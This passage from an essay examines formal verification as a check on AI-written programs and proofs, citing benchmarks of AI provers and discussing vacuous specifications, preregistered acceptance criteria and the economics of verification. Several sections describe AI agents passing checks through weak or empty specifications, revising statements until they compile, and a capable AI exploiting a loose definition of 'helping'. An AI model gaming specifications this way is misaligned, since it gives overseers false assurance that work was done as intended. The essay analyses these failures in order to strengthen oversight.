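For computer programs, a proof-checking kernel can replace the judge. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient checks the proof with a small program. The idea was hard to apply widely because writing the proofs took so much work, but AI has quickly reduced that work.

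In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The best single model succeeded on 18% of the tasks in Lean, 31% in Verus and 68% in Dafny. The paper's headline figures of 27%, 44% and 82% count a task as solved if any of the models solved it. In Verus and Dafny, an automatic solver does much of the proving.

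A year later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems about the 1,007 programs in a newer benchmark. One program reverses the digits of a number and returns 0 if the result is too large to store. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The benchmark's creators had reported a 13.95% success rate for GPT-5.5, but that model had one attempt per problem and wrote its proofs for Verus, while Claude could revise its proofs after seeing Lean's error messages. In a separate test with up to ten attempts per problem, Claude solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs, but only 18 on the first attempt.

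These tasks supplied both the program and the specification. Larger projects are harder because a change in one file can break proofs in others. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write all the code and proofs for 43 projects with many interdependent parts. The best agent completed 27, and there were 10 that no agent completed.

Writing the specification is now a more serious obstacle. On the benchmark that Claude later solved, GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs from a description 92% of the time but acceptable specifications only 48% of the time. A proof also covers only what the specification states. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that produced verified programs for 52 of 100 programming contest problems. Only six of the 52 passed the contest's tests, while 44 were too slow and two used too much memory.

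The percentage of programs that a solver accepts can therefore be very misleading. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method with Claude Opus 4.7 and found that Dafny accepted 99.1% of the resulting programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no condition on the result, so Dafny had proved only basic properties, such as that the program finishes. Only 1.9% referred to a separately written specification. Some of the rest may still have had meaningful conditions, since a good condition doesn't have to refer to a separate file.

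Even a condition that refers to the specification can be too weak, as lean-zip's round-trip theorem would have been on its own. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, which requires every program to refer to a specification, 11% to 15% of verified programs still failed hidden tests.

As a partial remedy, Ye's team lets agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, and this exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. The method can't expose a specification that is too easy, because an agent whose only goal is to pass gains nothing by reporting one.

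### Fixing the question before the answer

Translating written mathematics into Lean is the same kind of conversion, and it can go wrong in the same way when an AI keeps revising the statement until a version compiles. The obvious precaution is to decide what counts as success before the AI starts, as scientists do when they preregister a trial.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) turns this into a procedure for AI-produced research. A person states the claims and the acceptance conditions, and nobody may change the list of claims once checking starts. Several tools check each claim. The AI writes each tool's input directly from the original wording, so that a mistake in one input isn't copied into the others. It also translates each input back into plain language, for example "the code checks the identity for a = 2, b = 3 only". An auditor can change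 one assumption and rerun the check, and if it still passes when it should fail, the check never used that assumption.

One claim in their demonstration was that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. This could mean exactly 0.37, or 0.37 after rounding. The AI checked both readings, because the procedure doesn't let it choose the one that is easier to confirm. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Lean and the Wolfram Language disproved the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB couldn't decide either reading. The person who made the claim then has to say which reading they meant.

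Eigner and colleagues tried their checking tools on only two claims and didn't run the later audit on them, so nobody knows how many errors the procedure would catch. They also point out that the same AI wrote the input for all three tools and could have misread a claim the same way each time. Fixing the conditions in advance protects against an AI that changes them later, but it doesn't help if the conditions were wrong from the start.

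### When the checkable question is narrower

Some questions become checkable only after somebody settles a disagreement. Suppose a company asks whether its hiring software is fair. One checkable version is whether the software accepts the same share of applicants from two groups. Another is whether it makes equally few mistakes about each group. If 50% of one group's applicants are qualified and 20% of the other's, software that picks exactly the qualified people passes the second test and fails the first. A proof can establish either result with certainty, but it can't determine which test the company should use. Somebody who reads only that the software was "proved fair" wouldn't know that there was a choice.

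In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues that formal methods are the best available way for people to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves, because people then have to check only the statement being proved, not the proof. Miranda thinks that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be put into mathematical form.

The argument is strong when the statement is short and people have already vetted the definitions, as with the Riemann hypothesis, but weaker when the definitions fill thousands of lines, as with the classification of finite simple groups. Even if love can be expressed mathematically, people could propose many different formulas for it, and no kernel can verify which one is right.

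The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), which is sympathetic to the approach, describes two obstacles. The elicitation problem is the difficulty of getting people to say precisely what they want. The "world-spec gap" is the difference between the specification and the real world. For example, engineers might prove that a program never sends a password over the network, but an attacker could still work out the password from how long the program takes to respond.

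A more capable AI makes both obstacles more serious, because it is better at finding outputs that satisfy a specification without doing what people wanted. Formal methods are therefore more promising for enforcing precise limits, such as which files an AI may change, than for making sure it pursues a broad goal such as helping its user. A limit that is slightly too strict usually causes some inconvenience, but a capable AI could exploit a slightly wrong definition of "helping" on every task.

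### Who pays for the checking?

As AI makes work cheaper to produce, checking becomes a larger share of the total cost. If a report costs $100 to write and $50 to check, checking is a third of the total. If AI cuts the cost of writing to $1, checking is 98% of the total, and making the writing even cheaper can save at most $1 more.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory around this change. They argue that human attention and experience limit how much anyone can check, so AI's ability to do work grows faster than people's ability to confirm that it did what they intended. They call this difference the Measurability Gap. They also expect fewer people to be able to check AI's work, because people learn to spot mistakes by doing the junior work that AI is taking over.

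Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* summarises evidence that AI coding tools went from solving 4.4% of the problems in SWE-bench to 71.7% in a year, and that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%. The first figure shows that writing code became easier but doesn't measure how much work checking takes. The fall in employment is consistent with a future shortage of experienced checkers, but employers may have hired fewer young people for other reasons. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers is more direct evidence, since more than half still had no Lean code five weeks later.

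By contrast, the price of formal proofs has fallen. When a proof costs $1.20, the capacity to check programs with good specifications is no longer scarce, but the judgment needed to write a good specification, or to assess work that doesn't have one, still is.

Companies may also check too little even when they can afford more. Suppose 2% of an AI's outputs contain a fault that would cause a $10,000 loss, and a $50 check catches 90% of these faults. The check prevents an average loss of $180 per output, so it is well worth buying. But if customers and bystanders bear nine tenths of the loss, the company saves only $18 by paying $50, and a competitor that skips the check can charge less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the result competitive under-verification. A company that had to pay for the whole loss would have good reason to buy the check, and Christian Catalini expects the most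 successful companies to be those that understand the risks well enough to accept liability for what their AI produces.
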